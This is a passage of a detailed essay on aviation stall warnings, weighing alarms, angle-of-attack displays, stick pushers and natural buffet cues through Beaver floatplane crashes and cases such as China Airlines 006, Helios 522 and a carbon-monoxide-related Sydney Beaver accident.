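Two later crashes brought the disagreement back into the news. On 28 July 2023 an Air Nootka pilot was returning alone to Gold River, British Columbia. He found rough water in the usual landing area and turned towards a river lined with trees. During the turn the aircraft yawed and rolled by itself. He applied opposite aileron, but the roll got faster, as is typical in a stall. Lowering the aileron on a dropping wing increases that wing's angle of attack and can stall it more deeply. The aircraft crashed into the forest, seriously injuring him.

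The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A23P0091*, released in July 2024, used the crash to repeat the case for alarms. The crash is useful to the Board's case because the pilot had more than 10,000 hours of floatplane and coastal flying and the aircraft was within its weight and balance limits, so neither inexperience nor bad loading explains it. However, the tracking unit on board recorded a position only about every 15 seconds, so the crash cannot show whether there was any buffet.

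The other crash, at Red Lake, Ontario, on 16 June 2024, is harder to use as an argument for an alarm. The pilot took off with four passengers, and at about 100 feet he reduced power and partly raised the flaps. The flight manual says to partly raise the flaps at 500 feet. The aircraft began to sink and its speed fell to 60 mph. The pilot noticed, pushed the control wheel forward and applied full power, then turned right into the wind. At about 80 feet the aircraft stalled and rolled. One passenger later died in hospital.

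According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A24C0057*, released in June 2025, the aircraft was 334 pounds overweight. The operator had divided a group of eight between two aircraft using their average weight, and this one carried an unusually heavy passenger. The operator had also calculated a take-off weight just under an increased limit of 5,370 pounds, but that limit applied only if the extra weight was fuel in the wing-tip tanks, which were empty.

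Transport Canada could fairly describe this flight as outside the certified envelope. The pilot also knew he was slow and lowered the nose before the stall, which is what an alarm would have prompted him to do. An alarm might have sounded sooner, perhaps as the flaps came up, or discouraged the turn. But the main errors came earlier, in the loading and the premature flap retraction. In this report, the Board advised only that regulators, manufacturers and owners "may wish to consider" an alarm. Transport Canada told NWONewsWatch that it stood by its conclusion that alarms on the Beaver were not warranted.

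### What the accident counts can show

The Red Lake report gave a total of 23 occurrences since 1998 in which a Beaver stalled and hit the ground or water, with 47 deaths. Earlier reports gave lower totals, and new crashes alone don't easily explain such large differences.

| Board report | Beaver stall occurrences since 1998 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Tadoussac, released 2017 | 13 | 37, adding up the Board's list |
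| Hawk Junction, crash of 2019 | 15, including that crash | 40 |
| Air Nootka, released July 2024 | 17 | at least 38 |
| Red Lake, released June 2025 | 23 | 47 |

The count rose by six in under a year, and the death toll given in 2024 was lower than the one implied by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A19O0089* on Hawk Junction. The Board does not explain either change. One likely reason is that it does not investigate every accident in full. Transport Canada counted 13 stall accidents between 2001 and 2016, of which 11 had full investigation reports, and the Board's 2017 list also has 11 from those years. Later totals may include accidents with only a brief record.

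The number may rise again after a Beaver crash in northern Manitoba killed four passengers in September 2025. Global News' *Report into deadly Manitoba plane crash raises concerns about weight balance, fuel* (2026) describes the Board's finding that the centre of gravity was about 7.6 centimetres behind the limit, which can make recovery from a stall difficult or impossible. The article does not mention stall alarms.

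The Board treats risk as a combination of an accident's probability and its severity. Its figures are good evidence of severity. Ten of the 13 accidents in the 2017 count were fatal, compared with 17% of accidents to aircraft on floats in a 1993 Board study. The true gap is probably smaller, because the Board is more likely to investigate a fatal accident in full, but low stalls are still among the worst accidents a floatplane can have.

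Probability is harder to judge without the hours flown. If the fleet stayed at 382 aircraft from 1998 to August 2015, the 13 accidents amount to about one for every 510 aircraft-years. The Red Lake aircraft had averaged about 220 flying hours a year since 1963, and the Tadoussac aircraft about 430 since 1956. The fleet therefore had roughly one stall accident per 115,000 hours if the Red Lake aircraft is more typical, or one per 220,000 if the Tadoussac aircraft is.

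Neither figure is very informative without a rate for similar floatplanes that have alarms, such as Cessnas flying into the same lakes. Comparing Beavers with and without alarms would be better, but too few have them. At one accident per 510 aircraft-years, four Beavers with alarms would be expected to have only one stall accident in more than a century, even if the alarms did nothing. The count also leaves out flights on which a pilot felt the buffet and lowered the nose, so it cannot show how often the natural cue works.

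This weakens Transport Canada's claim about the accident record as much as it weakens the Board's case. The Board could still be right, because an alarm could be worth requiring even if Beavers stall no more often than other aircraft, provided it would prevent enough deaths to justify its cost. The useful evidence for that is what happened in each accident.

| What the aircraft was doing | Accidents | Deaths |
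|---|---|---|
| Taking off or climbing | 5 | 17 |
| Approaching or about to land | 4 | 12 |
| Abandoning a landing | 2 | 2 |
| Making a forced landing | 1 | 0 |
| Turning on a sightseeing flight | 1 | 6 |

These are the 13 accidents in the 2017 count, grouped by the Board's short summaries. Only the Tadoussac accident involved a steep turn on a sightseeing flight, the situation on which the Board based most of its argument. Some of the others may have involved steep turns, particularly on approach, but the summaries rarely give the bank angle. The Board's reasoning about low height applies to nearly all of the accidents, but its reasoning about a faint cue in a steep turn may apply to only a few.

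The Board listed the lack of a warning or of a working alarm as a cause or contributing factor in only three of these cases: a missed approach in 1998, the 2009 take-off crash in which the installed alarm was not working, and Tadoussac. In two more, including Lillabelle Lake, it called the missing alarm a risk. For most of the rest, the summaries record only that the aircraft had no alarm, which was true of almost every Beaver in the country, including those that landed safely.

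## The case that warning should give way to margin displays and automatic prevention

At Tadoussac, a horn might have given the pilot only a few seconds of warning. Some engineers and safety officials think a better last-moment warning is the wrong goal and would rather rely on margin displays, operating limits and training, or a system that lowers the nose automatically.

A display or an operating limit can help long before the stall horn sounds. An automatic push usually comes after the horn, when the aircraft is about to stall, but it doesn't depend on the pilot reacting.

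### Where the accidents happen

Much of the evidence comes from general aviation, which covers most civil flying outside the airlines. The General Aviation Joint Steering Committee (GAJSC), a partnership between the FAA and industry, reviewed 2,472 fatal accidents in the United States and classed 1,259 (51%) as loss of control. That figure is an upper limit on the accidents stall protection could have prevented, because pilots also lose control in other ways, such as becoming disoriented in cloud. AVweb puts loss of control at about 40% of fatal accidents and attributes most of those to stalls.

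Kish, Wilde and Kimberlin (2019) argue in *Flight Test Data Driven Development of Means of Compliance for Low-Speed Flight*, a study for the FAA, that attention to the stall itself comes too late. About 35% of the fatal accidents they considered happened below 1,000 feet, during the initial climb or the approach. They also cite a European study of 57 stall and spin accidents, 45 of which happened below 1,000 feet. That sample was uneven because it combined one year of fatal accidents with ten years of accidents to two Cirrus models. The Cirrus accidents are still informative because the manufacturer had designed those aircraft to resist spinning.

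The team then tested stalls in six common light aircraft and judged that all six stalled acceptably and recovered normally. Because their safety records still differed, it looked for causes earlier in the flight. This reasoning is plausible but not rigorous, since the team's own scores for stall behaviour ranged from 49 to 97 out of 100, and different types attract different pilots and uses.

Some of the earlier causes were easy to find. In previous tests by the same group, moving the flaps had made an aircraft pitch up by as much as 35 degrees in under six seconds when the pilot left the controls alone. In another aircraft, friction in the controls forced the test pilot to push the nose down after a stall, when relaxing the pull on the controls should have been enough. A technician fixed the problem by lubricating the control shaft.

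### A continuous display of the margin

An angle-of-attack display continuously shows how close the wing is to stalling. Cheap versions compare the air pressure at two holes in a probe under the wing, and some calculate the angle from the aircraft's motion without an extra sensor. Many use a scale on which 0 means no lift and 1 means the stall.

Lift grows roughly in proportion to the angle until shortly before the stall, so the reading is close to the fraction of the wing's maximum lift coefficient in use. In a level turn with load factor n, the wing must produce n × W = C_L × ½ρV² × S. At the straight-flight stall speed V_s, it produces W = C_L,max × ½ρV_s² × S. Dividing the first equation by the second gives:

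C_L / C_L,max = n × (V_s / V)²

Pilots commonly fly the approach at 1.3 times the stall speed, which gives a reading of about 0.59 with the wings level. At the same speed, a 30-degree bank raises the reading to 0.68 and a 50-degree bank to 0.92. The pilot can see the margin shrinking as the turn tightens, long before a horn would sound.

The FAA made the case for margin displays in a December 2024 bulletin, reprinted in Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *FAA SAIB 2024-07* (2025). A display helps a pilot fly close to the critical angle on purpose, for example to climb away from a hillside. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, recommended displays for this reason after an American Airlines crash into high ground.

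A margin display can also reveal a faulty airspeed reading. The crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 6231 forgot to switch on the heating for the tube that measures airspeed, and ice blocked the tube. The indicated speed kept rising as they climbed, so they kept raising the nose. The nose was 30 degrees up when an overspeed horn sounded, and ten seconds later the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, started. The aircraft stalled and the crew lost control. The FAA believes that a margin display and training in how to compare it with airspeed could have prevented the accident. That may be right, but the crew did not recover even with the stall warning.

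The FAA has made displays easier to install. According to Aviation Safety, a magazine for pilots, a GAJSC working group identified the rules for optional displays as an obstacle, and the FAA and industry acted on that finding. Kish and colleagues report that simple displays count as a minor modification, which requires a logbook entry but no supplemental type certificate, the formal approval for modifying a certified type.

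The 2024 bulletin recommends that owners of small aeroplanes install angle-of-attack alerting and train with it, but does not require either. The FAA said it saw no unsafe condition that would justify an order. Transport Canada's position on Beaver alarms is similar. The FAA's *2025 General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the same approach at the GAJSC, now called the Joint Safety Committee, which has developed 46 safety measures for voluntary adoption.

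### Do the displays reduce accidents?

The evidence so far does not show whether angle-of-attack displays reduce accidents. According to the FAA's *Angle of Attack Awareness* (2022), the GAJSC's working group "believes" that poor awareness of angle of attack has contributed to fatal accidents. This expert judgement about causes does not measure the effect of a display. The FAA's bulletin cites research from 1969 to 1977 on how the displays help pilots judge their margin, avoid stalls and recover from unusual attitudes, but it does not compare accident rates with and without them.

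Such a comparison would be difficult. A researcher would need to know which aircraft have displays, but installations are recorded in individual logbooks rather than a national register. Owners who pay for an optional safety device may also be more careful than other owners, which would make the device seem more effective than it is.

National accident figures cannot show whether margin displays prevent accidents, because even a large fall could have other causes. AOPA counted 1,097 general aviation accidents in the United States in 2023, 186 of them fatal. The fatal rate fell from 0.68 to 0.65 per 100,000 flight hours, but loss of control was still among the biggest categories.

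The FAA's bulletin also reports research in which pilots without training on a display could not use its information effectively. Displays differ between manufacturers. An article from GAJSC (2016) describes one with flashing red arrows and a voice, and another that clicks like a Geiger counter. A pilot who rents several aircraft may have to learn several systems, and the FAA has not decided whether to standardise them.

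### Staying away from the stall

Operating limits need no new equipment. An approach at 1.3 times the stall speed leaves enough lift for a level turn at up to about 54 degrees of bank. A 30-degree bank limit at that speed keeps nearly a third of the wing's maximum lift in reserve. Air Saguenay adopted a 30-degree limit after the Tadoussac accident, along with a minimum height that gives the pilot some room to recover if the wing stalls anyway.

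However, limits depend on pilots obeying them, and the Tadoussac pilot was already below the minimum height when he began his turn. A limit also does little for a pilot too busy to notice that the speed is falling.

Training is meant to help with this, but many private pilots get very little. According to NTSB (2016), they typically need only one hour each of ground and flight training every 24 months. At a 2015 forum, the agency also heard that pilots commonly relate stalls to airspeed alone and do not understand the critical angle of attack.

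The FAA's bulletin describes a situation that better training could prevent. A pilot reduces power to descend and leaves a simple autopilot to level off at a chosen altitude. The autopilot cannot add power, so if the pilot forgets to add it, the autopilot keeps raising the nose to hold altitude while the aircraft slows towards a stall. The pilot has done nothing abrupt and may not be touching the controls.

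Kish and colleagues concluded, however, that a universal training technique could not compensate for differences in how aircraft respond. When they extended the flaps or simulated an abandoned landing, the Mooney's control forces and pitching motion were in the opposite direction to the other aircraft's.

### The deep stall

On some aircraft, a stall can be impossible to recover from. Designers then have a much stronger reason to prevent it automatically.

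In an ordinary stall, the nose tends to drop as the wing loses lift. This reduces the angle of attack, and the pilot can reduce it further by pushing the column forward, because the elevator still works. On a T-tailed jet, the horizontal tail may start above the wing's turbulent air, but it moves down into it if the angle of attack keeps increasing. The elevator then produces little force when the pilot needs it to lower the nose.

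Two common features of early jets could make this worse. Engines mounted on the rear fuselage added to the disturbed air around the tail. Swept wings tended to stall first at the tips, which sit behind the rest of the wing, so losing lift there pitched the nose up. The aircraft could then settle into a deep stall, a steep descent with the nose near level. Its angle of attack stayed far above the critical value because the air was now coming from below, and the pilot might be unable to recover even with the column fully forward.

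On 22 October 1963, a test crew was stalling a prototype BAC One-Eleven, a British jet with a T-tail and rear engines, while its centre of gravity was far back. The aircraft entered a deep stall, and the crew could not get the nose down. All seven people on board died. An alarm would have been of little use, since the crew was stalling the aircraft deliberately and expected to recover.

After the accident, designers had to prevent stalls altogether in aircraft that could not recover from them, rather than rely on good warning before the stall and good behaviour after it. Manufacturers fitted a stick pusher to the One-Eleven and to other jets with poor stall recovery.

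### How automatic prevention works

A stick pusher uses its own motor, or the autopilot's, to push the stick forward when the angle of attack reaches a set value. AVweb gives a typical setting of about 0.97 on a scale where 1.0 is the stall. By the equation above, that is only about 1.5% above the stall speed, or 1.5 knots for an aircraft that stalls at 100 knots. The device keeps pushing until the angle falls below the value at which the stall warning began.

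Designers set the pusher to act this late to avoid unneeded pushes. They also have to keep it from reacting to every gust without making it too slow to respond to a real stall. *Development and Certification of a New Stall Warning and Avoidance System* describes how a redesign of the Learjet's vanes, computer, shaker and pusher improved the system's response without making it more sensitive to turbulence.

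Envelope protection is a broader approach, in which a computer resists or blocks commands that would take the aircraft beyond set limits. On an Airbus A320, for example, the computers normally keep the angle of attack below the stall even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. The GAJSC article describes a low-cost prototype, built and flown by the FAA, that could be added to the autopilots of existing light aircraft. The article predicted that loss-of-control accidents would soon end, but the 2023 accident figures suggest this was optimistic.

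### The flight tests of warnings and a pusher

Kish and colleagues tested several methods in the same aircraft, a twin-engine Diamond DA42 with computer-operated controls. Five evaluation pilots flew it from the right seat using a special control stick, while a safety pilot sat on the left. The system could give its signals separately or together. A reading of 1.0 meant an angle of attack just below the stall.

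| Reading | What the system did |
|---|---|
| At all times | Showed the angle of attack and flap position on a display |
| 0.7 | Gave a spoken caution and made the stick 5 pounds heavier to pull |
| 0.8 | Gave a more urgent spoken warning, added another 5 pounds and shook the stick |
| 0.9 for 0.2 seconds | Pushed the stick forward until the reading fell below 0.65 |

The display got good reviews. One pilot called it among the best he had seen, but thought all visual systems had the same problem: "Pilots who lose control are not looking at them". The pilots tended to miss spoken warnings among the cockpit's other sounds, although a woman's voice calling "Stall! Stall!" worked better than the original synthetic one. They had mixed views on the heavier stick and sometimes missed the first increase in force when busy.

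They generally found the stick shaker the most effective method. Since a shaker is a warning, this finding weakens the case for replacing warnings.

The pusher prevented the stall, but the researchers worried about using it near the ground. At first it pushed so hard that the people on board became almost weightless, though the researchers thought this would be easy to correct. The reading also briefly passed 0.8 during the practice approaches. This did not surprise them, because pilots often hold the aircraft close to the stall just before touching down, but a badly tuned pusher could lower the nose at that moment. The researchers also expected a pusher to be hard to add to existing light aircraft.

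These results support any ranking of the warning methods less strongly than the programme's size suggests. Only 11 of its 39 flights compared the methods, for a total of 12.5 hours. As in certification tests, the pilots were expecting the stall, so the results could not show how a distracted pilot would respond. The researchers called their ranking "purely qualitative".

They still used it to propose a points system for certifying aircraft that credits both natural behaviour and added devices. An aircraft would need at least 100 of 150 points, with up to 60 for its stall behaviour, 60 for its handling before the stall and 30 for safety devices. Even with every device, an aircraft would need 70 of the 120 points for natural behaviour. The researchers warned against simply adding up the devices' scores, because several warnings together could be less effective than those scores suggest.

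### When crews override the protection

On 18 June 1972, a British European Airways Trident, another T-tailed jet, took off from London Heathrow. Less than two minutes later, someone in the cockpit retracted the droops, the hinged front edges of the wings that allow slow flight, about 60 knots below the correct speed. This raised the stall speed above the aircraft's airspeed. The stick shaker and pusher operated within seconds. A crew member then pulled a lever that disabled the stall protection, and the aircraft entered a deep stall and crashed near Staines, killing all 118 people on board.

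There was no cockpit voice recorder, so nobody knows for certain why the crew disabled the stick pusher. They may have thought it was faulty. Designers let crews switch off a pusher because it might operate when no stall is coming, but the crew must then decide in a few seconds whether to trust it.

Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed on approach to Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009, killing 50 people. When the stick shaker started, the captain pulled the column back and the aircraft stalled. The stick pusher then moved the column forward, and he pulled back against it. The NTSB found that his "inappropriate response to the activation of the stick shaker" led to the stall, as quoted in the FAA's bulletin.

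The Colgan crash is a problem for every version of the argument for acting earlier, because the aircraft stalled despite the display, the operating rules, the warning and the pusher. A cue on the airspeed display showed the lower speed limit rising towards the current speed, but the NTSB found that neither pilot monitored it properly. The pilots had also broken the rule against unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight, and the airline's procedures for choosing approach speeds in icing were inadequate.

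The two crashes show that a device the crew can overpower or switch off still depends partly on their judgement. Pushers can still be useful, but the stalls they prevent may not appear in accident records.

### The objection from faulty sensors

Making an automatic system harder to override increases the danger when the system is wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of bad angle-of-attack data. Automatic protection may also switch off when its data become unreliable, as it did on Air France 447 in 2009 after ice blocked the airspeed sensors.

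A display can be wrong for the same reason as an alarm. AVweb reports that in the Phenom that crashed at Gaithersburg with its de-icing off, the low-speed band on the airspeed display was wrong, and so were the settings for the horn and pusher. Even a pilot who watched the display carefully would have seen more margin than the wing had.

A stick pusher would be hard to justify on the Beaver. The aircraft has no T-tail, and pilots can normally recover from its stall if they have enough height. At Tadoussac, where the aircraft was at 175 feet, a push just before the stall would probably have lost less height than the stall itself. But a pusher could also lower the nose while a pilot was landing on a short lake.

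The case for a display is stronger because it is cheap and could warn a pilot in a steepening turn well before the stall. At Tadoussac, with the flaps up, it would have read about 0.78 in a 50-degree bank even at 85 mph. But the pilot was probably looking outside, so a silent display might not have helped him. The FAA's bulletin also recommends an alert that the pilot can hear or feel, so the display would supplement a stall alarm.

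## Whether the natural cue appears, and is recognised, when it is needed

A pilot who is looking outside can miss a silent display. He can also miss buffet, the shaking that can precede a stall, and on some flights it may not occur. Transport Canada and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada agree that a Beaver shakes before it stalls when a pilot slows it gently in straight flight. They disagree about whether the same shaking will occur, and whether pilots will notice it, in the conditions that lead to accidents.

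A natural cue may not appear, or may appear too late. The operator may not recognise it because something harmless causes the same signs. An automatic system may cancel the effect that the operator would have noticed. In the worst cases, the fault itself dulls the operator's senses and judgement. A separate alarm helps with some of these failures more than others.

### When the wing gives little or no buffet

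A T-tail that misses the turbulent air is the easiest of these failures to deal with, because a test pilot will find it in an ordinary practice stall and the manufacturer can fit an alarm before selling the aircraft. The failure is much harder to find when the cue appears in the practice stall but not in other conditions.

A steep turn can shorten the natural cue. Suppose that a Beaver with its flaps up starts to shake at 65 mph in straight flight, 5 mph above the stall. The wing is then using (60/65)² = 0.85 of its maximum lift coefficient. A pilot slowing by 1 mph per second, as in a certification test, feels the shaking for five seconds before the stall.

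Suppose the pilot holds height and a steady 78 mph in a turn while the bank steepens by 5 degrees per second. The fraction in use is n × (60/78)², where n is the load factor. The shaking begins at the same angle of attack as before, when the fraction reaches 0.85 at 46 degrees of bank, and the aircraft stalls when it reaches 1.0 at just under 54 degrees. The shaking therefore lasts only about a second and a half before the stall, or less if the aircraft is also slowing down. The 5 mph margin and the rate of roll are invented, but faster manoeuvres shorten the interval whatever the margin.

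Engine power can make this worse. The propeller blows fast air over the inner wing, ahead of the tail, which can keep the flow there attached while the outer wing approaches the stall.

Transport Canada found that the Beaver gives little natural warning in some configurations, but the kind of alarm needed depends on whether the buffet is weak or brief. A horn that starts at the same moment as the buffet would help if the buffet is weak, because the horn is easier to notice. If the buffet is brief, that horn would be just as brief, so it would have to start earlier, which would cause more false alarms. Nobody knows whether the buffet at Tadoussac was weak, brief or both.

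### When something else causes the same signs

After the crash at Lillabelle Lake, the Board warned that a pilot could mistake the buffet that precedes a stall for turbulence. Gusts, or waves hitting the floats during take-off, may shake the aircraft every few seconds, and almost none of this shaking means that the wing is about to stall. A pilot who lowered the nose each time would be unable to take off, so it is usually sensible to ignore the shaking. But a pilot who has learned to do so may also ignore the buffet when a stall is close.

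The same thing can happen with cues from people. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, a case he chose because it involved no automation. The first officer noticed that the approach was too low and told the captain, who did not answer. The captain was incapacitated, possibly dead from a heart attack. But he was also president of the airline, often flew low and hardly ever answered such calls, so his silence seemed normal. The captain died, and the first officer and six passengers suffered serious injuries.

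The NTSB accepted that the silence alone would probably not have alerted the first officer, but thought the steep descent and high speed should have concerned him. United Airlines had already tested how well crews notice this kind of failure by having captains feign subtle incapacitation during simulator approaches. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and one in four simulated aircraft hit the ground.

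Few pilots learn this cue from experience. *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* (Woodruff, Thatcher and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for US airline pilots of 0.058 medical incapacitations per 100,000 flight hours, or about one in 1.7 million hours.

### An engine failure hidden by the autopilot

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco. In light turbulence the automatic throttles reduced power, then increased it. Three engines responded, but the outer engine on the right wing stayed at low power. About a minute and a half later it flamed out.

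The thrust from the other engines now pushed the nose to the right, which also made the aircraft roll right. Boeing taught pilots to correct this mainly with the rudder, the hinged surface on the fin, until the control wheel was roughly level. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel left, which moved surfaces on the wings. This left the aircraft flying slightly sideways, with more drag, so it lost speed and the autopilot had to turn the wheel further.

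The table below uses flight recorder data from the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP, N4522V* (1986).

| Time | Airspeed | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | 255 knots | Centred | Level |
| 10:12:30 | About 250 knots | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 243 knots | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | Still falling | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:14:33 | 225 knots | 22° left | 23° right |
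| 10:14:50 | 221 knots | 20° left | 64° right |

Until the autopilot reached its limit, the wings stayed almost level and the heading barely changed. The only signs in the cockpit that control was getting worse were the falling airspeed and the turning wheel. The captain was not holding the wheel and did not regularly check it. If he had been flying by hand, he would have had to make each correction himself.

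At 10:14:50 the captain disconnected the autopilot so that he could lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived. He regained control only after it came out of cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. Two people were seriously injured, and large parts of the horizontal tail had broken off.

The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. This explains the first two and a half minutes better than the final minute, because after 10:13:58 the aircraft was banking to the right, and the captain's attitude indicator, next to the airspeed indicator he was watching, showed the bank for about 50 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot. The NTSB gave his preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing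 factor.

Other cues failed during the dive. All three attitude indicators agreed, but the captain and first officer each thought their own had malfunctioned. At one stage the recorder showed speeds between 54 and 110 knots, far below the normal stall speed of about 155 knots at that weight. The crew said that the stick shaker never operated, and the NTSB could not explain why it had not or, if it had, why nobody noticed. A relief flight engineer also said he felt "no buffeting or shaking", although the NTSB attributed gaps in the recorder's data partly to vibration. People in a violent dive may not report buffet accurately afterwards, and perhaps may not notice it at the time.

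The strongest evidence against blaming the autopilot alone is that the same aircraft's right outer engine had lost power at high altitude on two flights in the previous four days, and both crews restarted it lower down and continued normally. The NTSB took this as proof that a crew had enough time to react. But both earlier failures happened as thrust was being reduced to idle, so the imbalance may have been smaller at first than on Flight 006, where the other engines were at high power.

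### Norman's argument about feedback

Norman used the China Airlines accident to argue that aviation's problem was poor feedback rather than automation itself. A pilot flying by hand corrects any difference between what the aircraft is doing and what it should be doing, and feels how much correction it needs. An autopilot makes the same corrections, but the pilot no longer feels the effort.

Norman asks the reader to imagine a captain handing control to a first officer. If the aircraft kept pulling to one side, the first officer would probably mention having to correct it more and more. An autopilot of the period would correct it silently until it could no longer compensate. Norman thought designers had not made the autopilot report its corrections partly because it worked without doing so. Only the people who had to take over after a failure needed the information.

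His other example of hidden compensation comes from a 1987 report to a NASA programme that collects voluntary safety reports. The crew of a three-engine jet had levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer saw the fuel falling in a tank that should not have been feeding any engine. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin, and only then noticed that the autopilot was holding the control wheel to the right. The wing was losing fuel, and the aircraft was already about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

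Norman later took part in an informal repeat of this flight in a NASA simulator. The second officer had read the report of the real incident but still missed the wheel's position because normal cockpit work drew his attention elsewhere. Norman's group concluded that the wheel was not very noticeable. One informal session proves little about pilots in general, but it shows that knowing about a cue in advance may not be enough.

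Norman wanted designers to provide continual, unobtrusive feedback, more like conversation between crew members, rather than simply add more alarms. He thought cockpits already had too many devices that buzzed when one measurement passed a fixed value. He admitted that nobody knew how to build the feedback he wanted. A program that watched for unusual control wheel movement would be easy to write, but the next failure would involve a different system.

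Norman's objection to simple alarms seems too strong for China Airlines 006. An alarm set to sound when the autopilot reached its 22.9-degree limit would have started 67 seconds before the captain disconnected it, while the wings were still almost level. A warning at 15 degrees would have come even earlier. Norman's broader point still holds, because someone would have had to foresee this particular failure before installing either alarm.

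Norman later applied the argument to automated cars. He thought automation was most dangerous when it did nearly everything, because the people supervising it would come to expect it to keep working.

### When the failure impairs the pilot

The pilots on Flight 006 could have seen the wheel if they had looked, but a pilot with hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body, may lose the ability to check for its symptoms. *Effects of acute hypoxic exposure on multiple-object tracking ability of flight trainees* notes that poor attention is the cognitive complaint people report most often during hypoxia. Hypoxia impairs both the attention a pilot needs to notice the symptoms and the judgement needed to interpret them.

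Helios Airways Flight 522 took off from Larnaca, Cyprus, on 14 August 2005 with 121 people on board. The switch that controls cabin pressure was in its manual position, and the pilots missed this in three sets of checks. The Boeing 737 failed to pressurise as it climbed. A horn sounded to warn of the high cabin altitude as the aircraft passed 12,040 feet, according to Code7700, an aviation website that reproduces the flight recorder timeline.

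The pilots misunderstood the horn. *Missed Opportunities* (Lacagnina, 2007) explains that the captain reported a take-off configuration warning, which tells pilots that an aircraft is not set up correctly for take-off. Hypoxia then incapacitated the crew. According to the FAA's *Helios Airways Flight 52, HCY522*, the automatic systems flew the aircraft into a holding pattern near Athens, where it stayed until both engines ran out of fuel. Everyone on board died.

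The aircraft in the Helios accident had an alarm, and it sounded, so the accident is not a clean example of relying on a natural cue, though it is often used as a warning about hypoxia. FlightGlobal's *Arguments and controversy surround crash report* lists the Greek investigators' direct causes, which include the pilots' failure to identify the horn, a light showing that the passenger oxygen masks had dropped, and a general caution light. The horn started early in the climb, when the pilots were probably still able to understand it, so hypoxia may not explain their first mistake, but it does help explain why they never corrected it. EASA's *Boeing 737 Cabin Altitude Warning Confusion* (2009) warned other operators about the same confusion four years after the accident.

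### Carbon monoxide in a Sydney Beaver

Carbon monoxide gives even less natural warning. It has no colour, smell or taste, as the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reminded pilots in *Are you protected from carbon monoxide poisoning?* It binds to haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, and leaves less haemoglobin available for oxygen.

On 31 December 2017, a Sydney Seaplanes Beaver (VH-NOO) took off from Cottage Point, north of Sydney, with a pilot and five passengers. The pilot had about 10,762 flying hours and had made at least 780 return flights to Cottage Point. Shortly after take-off he flew into Jerusalem Bay, an inlet surrounded by land higher than the aircraft. He had no need to enter the bay, and the aircraft had stopped climbing. About 1.1 kilometres into the bay, it entered a very steep right turn, its nose dropped and it hit the water, killing all six people on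 board.

Witnesses estimated the bank at 80 to 90 degrees. In a level turn at 80 degrees, the Beaver's flaps-up stall speed would be about 144 mph, so the ATSB's conclusion that the aircraft probably stalled is unsurprising. It was less clear why such an experienced pilot had flown into the bay at all. He could have turned earlier, and when he did turn he still had room to land straight ahead.

The ATSB's *Collision with water involving a de Havilland Canada DHC-2 Beaver aircraft* (2021) reports raised levels of carbon monoxide in the blood of the pilot and passengers. Exhaust gas very likely leaked through cracks in the exhaust system, then entered the cabin through holes left by three missing bolts. Before the passengers boarded, the pilot had taxied for up to 27 minutes with his door ajar, which probably increased his exposure. The ATSB thought he had almost certainly experienced symptoms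 such as confusion, disturbed vision and disorientation.

The pilot's training had very likely covered carbon monoxide. In the operator's checks earlier that year, he had performed to a high standard in steep turns and, separately, in a stall in the approach configuration. None of this would have helped much if the gas had already affected his judgement.

The aircraft carried a cheap, disposable carbon monoxide detector, though the rules did not require one. The detector had a chemical spot that changes colour. Sunlight had probably bleached the spot, and Sydney Seaplanes had no system for checking that its detectors still worked. Even a working detector of this type helps only if the pilot looks at it regularly. The ATSB called it passive, in contrast to electronic detectors that sound an alarm or flash a light.

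The spot detector was an added device, but it had the main weakness of a natural cue because the pilot still had to notice it. AOPA similarly criticises buffet as easier for a pilot to ignore than a horn. A warning that needs regular attention is a particularly poor choice for a gas that causes confusion.

The ATSB recommended that Australia's aviation regulator consider requiring active detectors in piston-engine aircraft weighing less than 5,700 kilograms. Investigators in other countries had already made similar recommendations, but regulators had not accepted them. Sydney Seaplanes fitted active detectors voluntarily. It also installed a stall warning system in its other Beaver before it resumed Beaver flights a month after the accident.

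An active carbon monoxide detector would probably have had a better chance of preventing this crash than a stall horn. The horn would have sounded only once the pilot was in serious trouble and probably confused. The detector might have sounded during the long taxi, while he was on the water and could switch off the engine.

Woodruff and colleagues propose monitoring the pilot's heart, breathing and behaviour, together with the state of the aircraft. They work for Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer with a commercial interest in such equipment. But they also want pilots to be able to report symptoms, and they agree that pilots' reports are most reliable before impairment becomes severe.

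*Estimating hypoxia-induced brain dysfunction and cognitive decline through exhaled breath monitoring* found that blood oxygen saturation alone did not significantly track changes in brain activity or cognitive function during hypoxia. An alarm based only on a fingertip oxygen sensor could therefore misjudge how impaired a pilot is. A cabin pressure or carbon monoxide detector avoids this problem because it measures the hazard itself, and it can sound before the pilot is impaired.

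### How well people recognise hypoxia

*Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure* (Hanakova, Socha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 23 healthy young adults, 17 of them active pilots. None had formal training in recognising hypoxia. Each person breathed through a mask during two 15-minute sessions of attention and spatial tests on a laptop. The mask supplied normal air in the first session and 9% oxygen in the second, equivalent to an altitude of about 20,300 feet. The participants did not know which was which, and the researchers asked them to report as soon as they thought they were hypoxic.

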